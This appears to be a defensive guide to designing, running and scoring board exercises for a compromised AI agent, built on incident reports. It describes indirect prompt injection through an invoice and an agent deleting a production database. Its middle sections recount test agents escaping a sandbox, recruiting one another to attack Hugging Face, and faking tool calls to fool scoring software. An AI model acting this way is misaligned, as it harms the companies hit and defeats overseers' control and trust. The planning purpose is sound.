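# Board exercises for a compromised AI agent: how to design, run and score them

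## What the exercise is and why agents change it

A board exercise for a compromised AI agent is a rehearsal in which the people who would respond to the real event, from engineers to directors, work through an invented one. In it, software that the company itself installed, and gave access to its systems, starts doing harm. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards body NIST, set out a method for such rehearsals, and much of it still holds. An agent breaks two assumptions behind the older rehearsals. It signs in with a valid credential, so every sign-in looks normal, and it may finish its work before the people who must stop it have reached one another.

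### Agents and their keys

An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, contrasts agents with chat systems, which only give advice. People set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then carries out actions over time. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes a loop in which the model plans, selects a tool, executes the action and updates its record of the current state until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. The tools commonly include a web browser, files and databases, email, payments and messages to other agents.

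In an invented example, an accounts department uses an agent to open the invoices that suppliers email, match them to orders and prepare the payments. Each action the agent takes through connected software, such as looking up a supplier's bank details or sending a payment, is a tool call.

To reach the payment system, the agent needs a service credential, which is a key or account that a company issues to software so that it can sign in without a person. A nightly backup program uses the same kind of credential. In return for the credential, many systems issue an access token, a short-lived pass that the agent shows with each request. The token may keep working for a while after the company cancels the credential, much as a hotel key card may still open the door after the desk cancels the booking.

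A planted instruction is text hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent treats as an order. An invoice might carry a line in white type on a white page telling any AI system that processes it to replace the supplier's account number. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent. The indirect attack works because the model receives the owner's orders and the supplier's document together, as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Dehghantanha's survey of work up to 2025 reports that such attacks have taken over real agents from start to finish, and that defences help but are not yet reliable.

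### Three ways an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one that acts against its owner's intent. The definition is broad because the harm can start with an attacker's text, the agent's own task or a thief.

Most people think first of manipulation by text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The text can also come from inside the company. In another example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority over either.

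An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by pursuing its task in a way its owner would never have approved. The agencies imagine an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts a small real case from press reports in August 2026. An AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

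In an earlier and much more damaging case, on 24 April according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses depend on, along with the backups stored with it. The agent's task concerned a staging environment, a copy of the system on which developers try out changes. Railway (2026), the cloud provider that hosted the database, traced the deletion to a long-lived token with access to the whole account, which the agent had found on a developer's machine. In this report's terms, the token was a service credential because it did not expire after a short time. It was valid, but nobody had given it to the agent for this task, and Railway's system could check only the token's validity, not whether the agent was permitted to use it.

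The last possibility is that someone steals the secret keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other software and other agents. The six agencies point out that this happens when a company leaves keys or tokens unchanged for long periods, shares one among several agents or protects them badly. The thief then acts under the agent's name, while the agent itself may be doing nothing.

Real compromises will not always fit one category. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to it. Through that tool, the attacker gains all the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments by sending the agent carefully worded requests. The attack is partly manipulation and partly the use of someone else's access. For an exercise, the exact label matters less than the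 players' uncertainty at the start about which kind of compromise they have.

### Why the logs do not tell them apart

Suppose that at 02:14 the invented accounts agent changed a supplier's bank details. The database log has one line, which records the time, the agent's account name, a successful sign-in and a changed record. Three different events could have produced that line. The agent may have followed an instruction planted in an invoice. It may have been told to clear every invoice whose account number did not match the record, and overwritten the record because that was the shortest way to clear them. Or a thief may have used the agent's key. The log doesn't show what the agent had read beforehand or who was really sending the request, and the three cases differ only on those points.

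The six agencies make the same observation about the purchasing agent, whose actions under a trusted identity leave audit logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection". In their view, automatic detection does not solve this problem, because companies tune it to recognise normal behaviour, and a request under a familiar name to a familiar system looks normal until somebody confirms that it was not.

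Logs can still help investigators. A thief who works from an unfamiliar network may leave an unfamiliar address in the log, and a company that has stored what its agent read can search it for planted text. The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory and the model's internal reasoning for purposes like these. They also concede that the resulting logs are very large and often repetitive or loosely structured, which makes useful entries hard to find quickly. Investigators also can't simply run the agent again to see what happens, because the same prompt can lead to different actions from one run to the next.

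The remedy depends on the cause. Cancelling the agent's key and issuing a new one shuts out a thief, but it doesn't remove a planted instruction still in the inbox, which the agent will read again with its new key.

### What valid credentials and speed take away

An exercise about an ordinary intruder can open with an alarm, such as a run of failed sign-ins or a malware alert. An agent that has a valid credential and does its harm through the tools it uses every day sets off neither. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway about the PocketOS deletion, describes an interface that had always worked the same way. A program proves who it is and calls a command, and the command runs. The agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is a routine automatic program that builds and releases software), so there was no failure to raise an alarm about.

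The company is then likely to discover the problem only after it has done damage, when a customer finds the service gone or a supplier calls about a missing payment. The trade publication SC Media therefore advises companies to start some AI scenarios after a control has failed, for instance with a fraudulent transfer that has gone through and an audit trail that looks right.

An AI agent can do serious damage before executives have time to meet. SC Media notes that many response plans assume there will be time to investigate, verify and consult. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). SC Media's example of a decision too urgent for executives to confer over has a 20-minute deadline, which is about 133 times as long as the deletion took.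 The OECD's incident monitor generates its summaries with AI, so the nine-second figure should be treated with some caution, but the deletion would have been too fast for a meeting even if the figure were far too low.

No director or engineer could have decided anything in those nine seconds. Beforehand, somebody could have limited what the key was able to delete, or put a delay on deletions. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for data that people deleted through its dashboard, and after the incident it extended the delay to deletions that programs made through its programming interface. In the 30 hours afterwards, a company in this position has customers to answer and a recovery to direct, and Railway did recover the data. An exercise on such an event should therefore look at what the company settled in advance and how people use the hours that remain, without implying that a well-run meeting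 would have saved the database.

Much of what a company can settle in advance is decision rights. A decision right is a named person's authority to take a given step, such as stopping an agent, without asking anyone else. SC Media adds that, because the named person may be asleep or on an aeroplane, the plan also needs a time limit and another named role that takes over when the limit passes.

A compromised agent that alters a few records a day, or a thief who uses the agent's key sparingly, could go on for weeks without anyone noticing. A set of exercises that included only fast incidents, such as those over in nine seconds, would not test that weakness.

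The six agencies want companies to handle agents within their established cyber security frameworks, and SC Media also recommends adding branches to existing response plans rather than writing new ones. The agencies tell companies to develop and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", but leave the design of the test to others.

### Tabletop and live exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players say what they would do as a facilitator reveals events. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes the scenario as scripted and the setting as informal and stress-free. In a live exercise, people or systems carry out the actions, either in a test range or, within limits, on production systems. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Incident Exercising Technical Standard* (2023) adds that live play runs close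 to real time and that different participants typically receive different information.

Grance and colleagues make this distinction a little differently in the NIST guide. They use "functional exercise" for people performing their duties in a simulated environment, and reserve "test" for checking, with measurable results, that a system works. A live exercise with an agent usually needs some of both, because it has to show whether a person gives the order to stop and whether the software then stops.

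The format determines what an exercise can show. If the head of security says at a tabletop that she would cancel the agent's key, the discussion establishes that she knows it is her job. Only a live exercise can show that she can do it at two in the morning and that the agent stops when she does. Live exercises take more effort to prepare, which is one reason why the NCSC considers them best suited to organisations with mature plans.

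An inject is a piece of information the facilitator gives players at a planned moment. For the invented accounts department, a reasonable first inject would be "A supplier has called to ask why its payment went to a bank it has never used." The facilitator presents the scenario, asks the questions and keeps the discussion on time and focused on its purpose. CISA (2020) also recommends someone who can control strong personalities and who knows the subject without dominating the conversation. Such a person is harder to find when the chief executive is among the players. Players should expect to decide on incomplete information, as NCSC's *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation* tells organisers, because they would have to do the same in the early hours of a real incident.

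### The board, the management and the six things to test

In a crisis, management runs the response and the board oversees it. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Snapshot of Governing Through a Cyber Crisis* (2024), directors should be ready to become actively involved, and should oversee and support management's key decisions. Under the NCSC's standard for exercise providers, operational staff make the first assessment and escalate it, managers translate technical detail into business risk and make the tactical decisions, and the board deals with the effect on the whole business, reports to legal and regulatory bodies, and external communications. Directors aren't expected to switch off an agent under either document, but they can insist before the event that somebody has the authority to do so. Afterwards, apart from their legal duties, they have to judge whether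 the response was good enough.

An exercise for this event should test six things:

- Attribution: establishing which agent, credential, person or outside party caused an action, and why.
- Containment: stopping further harm by cutting the agent's access, its running work and its effects on other systems.
- Evidence preservation: saving the records that explain the event before repairs, routine deletion or the agent itself destroys them.
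- Partner communication: reaching the outside companies that the agent has affected, or whose help the response needs, through a channel both sides can trust.
- Legal disclosure: deciding whom the company must notify, by what deadline, and what it can truthfully tell them so far.
- Escalation to the board: getting the matter to directors early enough, and clearly enough, for their decisions to count.

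## What recent incidents show an exercise must test

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a day, the two companies didn't know they were investigating the same event. Both have since published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have studied how the agents behaved. Exercise designers can therefore see which warnings arrived and what people decided when they read them.

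### Twenty-four days at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have had no open route to the internet, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents left the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to solve their test problems. Nobody had told them to attack a company, and no outsider had tampered with them. The coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database had also gone wrong while pursuing its own task.

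On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders to systematic probing of machines inside the research network. The responders correctly traced the probing to agents in a test run. The agents were using an internal service, which OpenAI had provided for a different purpose, to leave messages for one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

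A week later the agents' activity overloaded the same service and it broke down. On Sunday 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, kept its stored data, cancelled the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses. On 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

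Much of this was good practice. Within two days OpenAI had preserved evidence, informed an outside partner and, as far as it knew, contained the problem. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, even though the responders of 27 June had found it and another internal team had seen an agent use it in late May. The repair also fixed only flaws in a piece of software, leaving the agents no less likely to look for a way round their limits. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

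The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The agents began with working keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited weaknesses in the company's own systems. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the expert Jeff Brown notes that the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's findings by the technology firm noze, several of Hugging Face's defences produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time.

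Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company said it had informed the police and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. It admitted that it did not know which model the agents ran on and was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It had also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

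On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. It was shortly after five in the morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. Some of those secrets belonged to the monitoring tool.

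On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, so each company had part of the evidence linking the incidents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 24 days after the first of these alerts.

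An exercise should test who decides whether an agent keeps working after staff have caught it doing something it should not, when nobody has yet reported any harm. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Jake Williams, another IANS expert, considers its failure to add monitoring once it knew what its agents were doing "nothing short of negligence". But the on-call staff of 27 June deserve some sympathy, because OpenAI had set the agents to hack and the alert showed them hacking, although not quite where they should have been.

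The exercise can set a similar incident on a Saturday in the invented accounts department. The engineer on call learns that the invoice agent has been opening payroll folders, which it has no reason to read. Nothing is missing, and several hundred supplier payments are due on Monday. The players have to say whether the agent should keep running over the weekend and who makes that decision.

Better alarms would not be enough. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company's estimate may be right, but the alarm did work on 27 June. California's attorney general alleges a similar gap between detection and response in a later incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked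 Hugging Face*, he filed a lawsuit on 16 November accusing OpenAI of letting a training run continue for two hours on 20 September, although it had detected within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox. No court has tested the allegation.

### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. These figures come from its own summary, reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The recovered actions average about 2.7 a minute over the 6,466 minutes, for all the agents combined.

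A person can type commands at that rate, but not continuously for four and a half days. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face worked mainly from the records of one outside machine that the agents used as a base. The rate also varied widely between days, with noze reporting 1,135 actions on 10 July (less than one a minute) and 7,677 on 11 July (more than five a minute).

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on Hugging Face's account, that most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, adds that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's concern was how quickly the agents could replace a failed approach with another.

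At the average rate, agents would take about 160 actions during an hour-long meeting, and the people in the meeting would struggle to pick out the few that had worked. The PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to delete the whole database, because its token allowed it to. The two cases suggest that the harm done before a meeting depends more on what an agent's credentials permit than on how many actions it takes a minute. An exercise that only speeds up events would miss the effect of those credentials.

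### Agents that recruited other agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and intended to keep each one isolated. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read the agents' messages to one another for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in about five days. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

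Few of the agents that joined had started with such a plan. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

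One agent made itself a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point accepted work that traced back to this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little of their working budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

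METR's evidence is mixed on whether stopping the coordinator would have stopped the other agents. The coordinator's share of the assignments had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, as other agents took over the organising. But activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on the morning of 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators. The researchers do not know why the runs ended, and they note that the attack was producing little that the agents could use. Players in an exercise should at least have to find out which other agents have read the compromised agent's messages before they report that they have contained it.

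At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied also considered tampering with those transcripts. Of about 1,300 transcripts, 96 contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The faked calls that the researchers noticed were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the software that scored their work, and there was no sign that they were trying to fool human investigators. Even so, a company that relied on an agent's own transcript would have had a few false entries in its evidence.

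It took longer to establish why the attack happened than who carried it out. Hugging Face concluded from its evidence that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded six weeks after the intrusion that their main goal was to learn how the scoring software worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page updated monthly, explains that the company first treated the event mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models resorting to strategies that nobody had intended. A board that won't make any decision until it knows the cause could wait a long time.

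METR's study has important limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The study did not cover OpenAI's investigation or response, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July relies on OpenAI's own statements.

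### A stolen connection: Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, data thieves used an AI agent's access without manipulating the agent itself. Many businesses had connected Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift signed in to their Salesforce accounts with tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), thieves stole those tokens and used them from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

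The thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). A request with a stolen token would have looked to Salesforce like a request from Drift. The thieves were using the victim's connection to a supplier, so the victim had no misbehaving agent to stop and no planted instruction to find.

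On 26 August, Google published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory about a theft from Salesforce accounts. Two days later, Google added that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. A company that had cancelled only its Salesforce tokens in those two days would have had to start again.

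According to *UNC6395*, Larsen's short summary named after Google's label for the thieves, they searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Any key they found would have kept working until its owner changed it, even if every Drift token had been cancelled.

A useful exercise on this case tests whether players know what a supplier's agent can reach inside the company, and who can cut that connection today without waiting for the supplier. Many players won't know what the agent can reach, because the person who connected the tool may have been a sales manager who left two years ago. Once the players have listed the tokens they cancelled, the facilitator can announce, as Google had to, that more tokens need cancelling.

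### Two weeks' work in ten hours

In the third case, a human attacker used AI agents to carry out a ransomware attack on an unnamed business. Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the attack. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (2026) estimates that the intrusion would normally have taken human operators about two weeks. With agents, the attacker needed less than ten hours.

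The attacker got in through a public connection point and used agents to map the company's systems. The agents searched the company's program code for passwords and tokens that developers had left in it, and the attacker used what they found to obtain administrator keys. The attacker then used stolen cloud keys to run further work on the company's AI services, at the company's expense. Some of that traffic would have looked like normal AI use to the company's staff. The attacker also tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but a rule that blocked unapproved changes to those files prevented it.

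Unit 42 also found that the attacker had used agents to set up several ways back in, through different accounts and automatic processes. It therefore advises companies to revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts all at once. If a company closes these routes one at a time, the attacker can use any still open to restore the others.

The evidence is thinner than for the Hugging Face intrusion. Unit 42 sells protection against attacks of this kind, and no one else, including the victim, has published a separate account. Some of the evidence that the attacker used advanced AI comes from the attacker's own claims during ransom negotiations, although the investigators also found traces consistent with it, such as files used to pass notes from one agent to another. They write that the attacker breached the network "autonomously", but in a caption they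 credit the human with setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions. The caption's version seems the safer basis for an exercise.

The exercise should test whether the players can close every route in at the same time, and whether one person has the authority to order it. That order would probably also stop some of the company's normal business. If the head of security can cancel keys and end sessions, but only the head of engineering can freeze software releases and only the head of cloud operations can isolate cloud accounts, the company must reach three people before it can do what Unit 42 recommends.

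### How far a laboratory's incident applies elsewhere

An ordinary company's agent is unlikely to do what OpenAI's agents did. Those agents ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its public products. An internal prototype, which OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part, but with reduced safeguards. The agents were working on hacking tasks, some of which, by mistake, had no solution. An accounts department would therefore learn very little from an exercise in which the fictional invoice agent discovers unknown software flaws and recruits 700 other agents.

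OpenAI argues that the lesson is wider because criminals will deliberately run groups of agents like these, and that businesses should treat this as a credible near-term threat. This is a forecast, but the attack that Unit 42 investigated already partly fits it. Jessica Hebenstreit, also of IANS, objects that OpenAI tells defenders to learn from the incident without telling them what they can do.

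The response is much more relevant to other companies than the attack. Many companies will have several agents that share a credential, as OpenAI's did. An engineer anywhere can explain an alert correctly and then set it aside, and managers can let work resume two days after a repair without hearing everything the engineers found. None of this requires an advanced model. noze points to a shared account at Hugging Face that had full administrator rights because of a configuration error, and argues that many other organisations have similar errors that nobody has noticed. IANS recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and that they rehearse for agents that pursue a legitimate goal in an unintended way.

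It is hard to judge from outside how common such events are. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and that it had made 27 of these cases public. The allegation is also unproven, and the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI tests agents on a scale few other companies approach, so an accounts department can't use the figure to estimate its own rate of incidents.

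A company can also face an incident like this without running an agent itself. OpenAI's agents entered four accounts at four outside services, according to Forlini. They also found a program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, and used it as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform remained intact. The customer had no part in OpenAI's tests, but the attack ran through the server it rented. An exercise for a company in that position could open with a phone call from a stranger who says the company's server is attacking them.

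## Choosing the purpose, the players and the format

Before writing a scenario, the designer should decide what result would count as a failure. Hurley reports in the trade publication IT Brew that Howard Foard, who directs wargames at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients who request a tabletop exercise why they want one. In the same article, the security researcher Brian Donohue warns that people without a clear plan end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing to measure afterwards.

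### Writing an objective that players can fail

An exercise objective is more useful if the players can fail to meet it. For example, the objective could be that a named person orders the agent stopped within 15 minutes of the alert. The players fail if the order takes longer than 15 minutes, if several people agree that somebody should stop the agent but nobody does, or if the person who gives the order has no authority to give it. Raising awareness of the risks of AI agents is a weaker objective, because any group that talks about agents for two hours has met it.

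The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American method in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), or HSEEP. Under HSEEP, objectives should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In the document's example, city staff must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first learning of it, as the city's emergency plan requires. The method is still in use. In June, the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited comments on a proposal to collect documents under the programme.

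People who ask for measurable objectives often still write ones that nobody could fail. Foard's example for executives is to practise deciding whether to pay a ransom and whether the incident is material (important enough to investors that the company must disclose it), while considering financial, legal, operational and reputational risks. Executives could meet that objective just by discussing these questions. A stricter version would require counsel to say within an hour whether the incident is material and to write down the facts behind the answer.

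The designer also has to specify when the clock starts. It should start with the alert, because the agent keeps working whether or not anyone has read it. OpenAI's order to stop its test runs would have missed a 15-minute target by more than five hours, measured from the alert of 19 July. The response time might look much better if the clock started only when somebody read the alert.

Fifteen minutes is only an illustration, and it would have been far too long for the PocketOS deletion. A company should base its time limit on what its own agent could do in that time. If even one minute is too long, a human order is the wrong protection, and the exercise should test a technical limit on the agent instead.

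A time limit fits awkwardly into an ordinary tabletop exercise. CISA's planner handbook (2023) encourages players to decide "without time pressure" and says an exercise can succeed even if the group doesn't finish every item. That suits a first discussion of who does what. For a decision about stopping an agent, the facilitator can run a real clock and then switch it off. The designer can also choose an objective that needs no clock, such as having the players name the person who may stop the agent and that person's deputy, with both names matching the written plan.

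An objective that people can fail is compatible with FEMA's advice that facilitators remind tabletop players they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". Some designers may worry that such an objective will make directors defensive, but if the players name the wrong person, the company has learned that its plan is unclear, and nobody needs a reprimand. The designer has to settle the criteria in advance because, as Grance and colleagues explain in the NIST guide, the note-taker must know what to record.

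A ninety-minute exercise can cover about three such objectives. The introduction takes ten minutes and the discussion afterwards takes twenty, which leaves an hour, or twenty minutes for each decision.

### What earlier AI exercises set out to do

Governments have been running AI exercises since at least 2024, mostly to gather ideas. On 13 June 2024, CISA held what WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes as the US government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through a fictional cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims were to explore and assess aspects of information sharing and response.

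Nobody could have failed to meet those aims, but they made sense at the time because CISA was collecting material for a playbook on how companies and governments should work together on AI incidents. Its second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which was a more demanding purpose because the draft could turn out not to work. CISA has published the scenarios, which designers can adapt.

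The French cyber security agency ANSSI held a larger exercise, with 250 participants, on 11 February 2025 during the AI Action Summit in Paris. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), the briefing for facilitators, describes an invented AI supplier with two customers. In the scenario, criminals use prompt injection to extract confidential data from a finance company through its office assistant. A state attacker tampers with the training data of an airport's video surveillance system, and an image shown to the cameras then causes a false alarm and an evacuation. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* treats the participants' discussion as the essential result.

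A board exercise can begin after the intrusion, as the French one did. The state attacker had broken into the supplier before play began, in what the briefing calls "concealed time", so the players could not have prevented the intrusion and had to deal with its effects.

The US Army's exercise of 27 April 2026 dealt with agents directly, but as a means of defence. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day at the Pentagon with 14 technology executives, who considered an enemy using AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. The Army called this a tabletop, but it is closer to what FEMA calls a seminar.

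Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the Army's cyber command, wrote down 19 points from the exercise, none of them a product. The most important was about how much risk to accept from agents that act on their own. Directors have to decide this too, and their answer determines how much a compromised agent can do before it needs a person's approval.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has an exercise closer in scale to a board meeting. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes it as a 60-minute role-play with no attacker. A data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while it is being used to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do with a system they need but no longer trust.

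Brennen adds that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, covering what to do with the system during those weeks. A good objective for a board exercise would be for management to produce the agent's plan within ten minutes or admit that there isn't one.

### A separate exercise or an amended one

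People who advise boards disagree about whether AI incidents need a separate exercise. Brown (2026), a security adviser at Microsoft, argues in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, that AI incidents do not look like cyber security incidents and that boards may be rehearsing for the wrong event. Brown expects directors to be asked why the company allowed the system to act as it did, more than how quickly they responded. The article's key points recommend AI-specific tabletop exercises that test when a matter goes to the board, how its committees decide and whether the documents are ready.

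SC Media instead prefers adding to existing plans. In its view, an AI incident raises familiar problems of identity, authorisation, logging, containment and accountability, but involves more people and machines and leaves less time to respond.

In-Q-Tel's figures give Brown some support. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% were unintentional, whereas a typical cyber exercise starts with an attacker. But those incidents occurred between 1988 and 2021, before companies began giving AI models credentials and tools on any scale, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents go wrong without an attacker. The Drift case also involved attackers, who used stolen tokens.

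The two sides also define an incident differently. CISA's first exercise concentrated on incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize" the security of an AI system or of others connected with it (Friedman, 2024, *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*). In-Q-Tel counts any undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes immediate or potential harm. The probing behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June clearly meets In-Q-Tel's definition, but the on-call staff could have argued about whether it met CISA's.

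SC Media is right about the plan, because at the start nobody knows whether an attacker is involved, and an engineer who has just woken up should not have to choose between a cyber plan and an AI plan. But Brown is right about the exercise, at least the first time. A company that takes last year's ransomware exercise and replaces the criminals with an agent will probably keep the old guest list and the old opening alarm. Then nobody will ask the manager who depends on the agent whether its work can stop, or make the players decide what to do about an agent that has not yet done any harm. Once the company has run one exercise built around an agent, using its existing response plan, later ones can be part of the ordinary cyber programme.

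### Comparing the formats

FEMA's rule is to choose the format based on the purpose. A discussion suits a company that wants to review a new plan, but testing whether staff can carry out the plan requires an exercise in which they act. The table applies this rule to a compromised agent. Its preparation times follow Grance and colleagues, who allow at least one month for a simple tabletop, three for a large or complex one and "a few months" for a functional exercise. A linked exercise, in which engineers and directors play the same event in separate rooms, counts here as complex.

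| Format | Preparation | Playing time | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board tabletop | One to three months | 60 to 90 minutes | Whether directors know their role and who holds each decision right | Whether management would have told them in time |
| Linked exercise | About three months | Half a day | What gets lost or delayed between the engineers and the board | Whether the agent stops when somebody gives the order |
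| Live exercise | At least a few months | Several hours to several days | Whether the order works, and how long it takes | How directors would judge the event, unless they play too |

A board tabletop of 60 to 90 minutes is shorter than the guides recommend. The NIST guide suggests two to four hours for senior staff, and CISA's templates allow four. In-Q-Tel's role-play suggests that an hour is enough for one hard decision, and directors are more likely to attend a short session. A short session needs a brief scenario, and Grance and colleagues warn that players given a long, detailed story often spend their time finding fault with it.

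Published cost figures are scarce and rough. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) puts a tabletop run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, but also says the cost often exceeds $50,000. The paper presents AI models as a cheaper way to run exercises, so high figures help its case. A company can instead start from one of the more than 100 sample manuals that CISA (2023) offers and use mainly its own staff's time. Linked and live exercises will usually cost more than a tabletop of the same quality because they need more staff to run them, and live exercises also need a safe environment in which the agent can misbehave.

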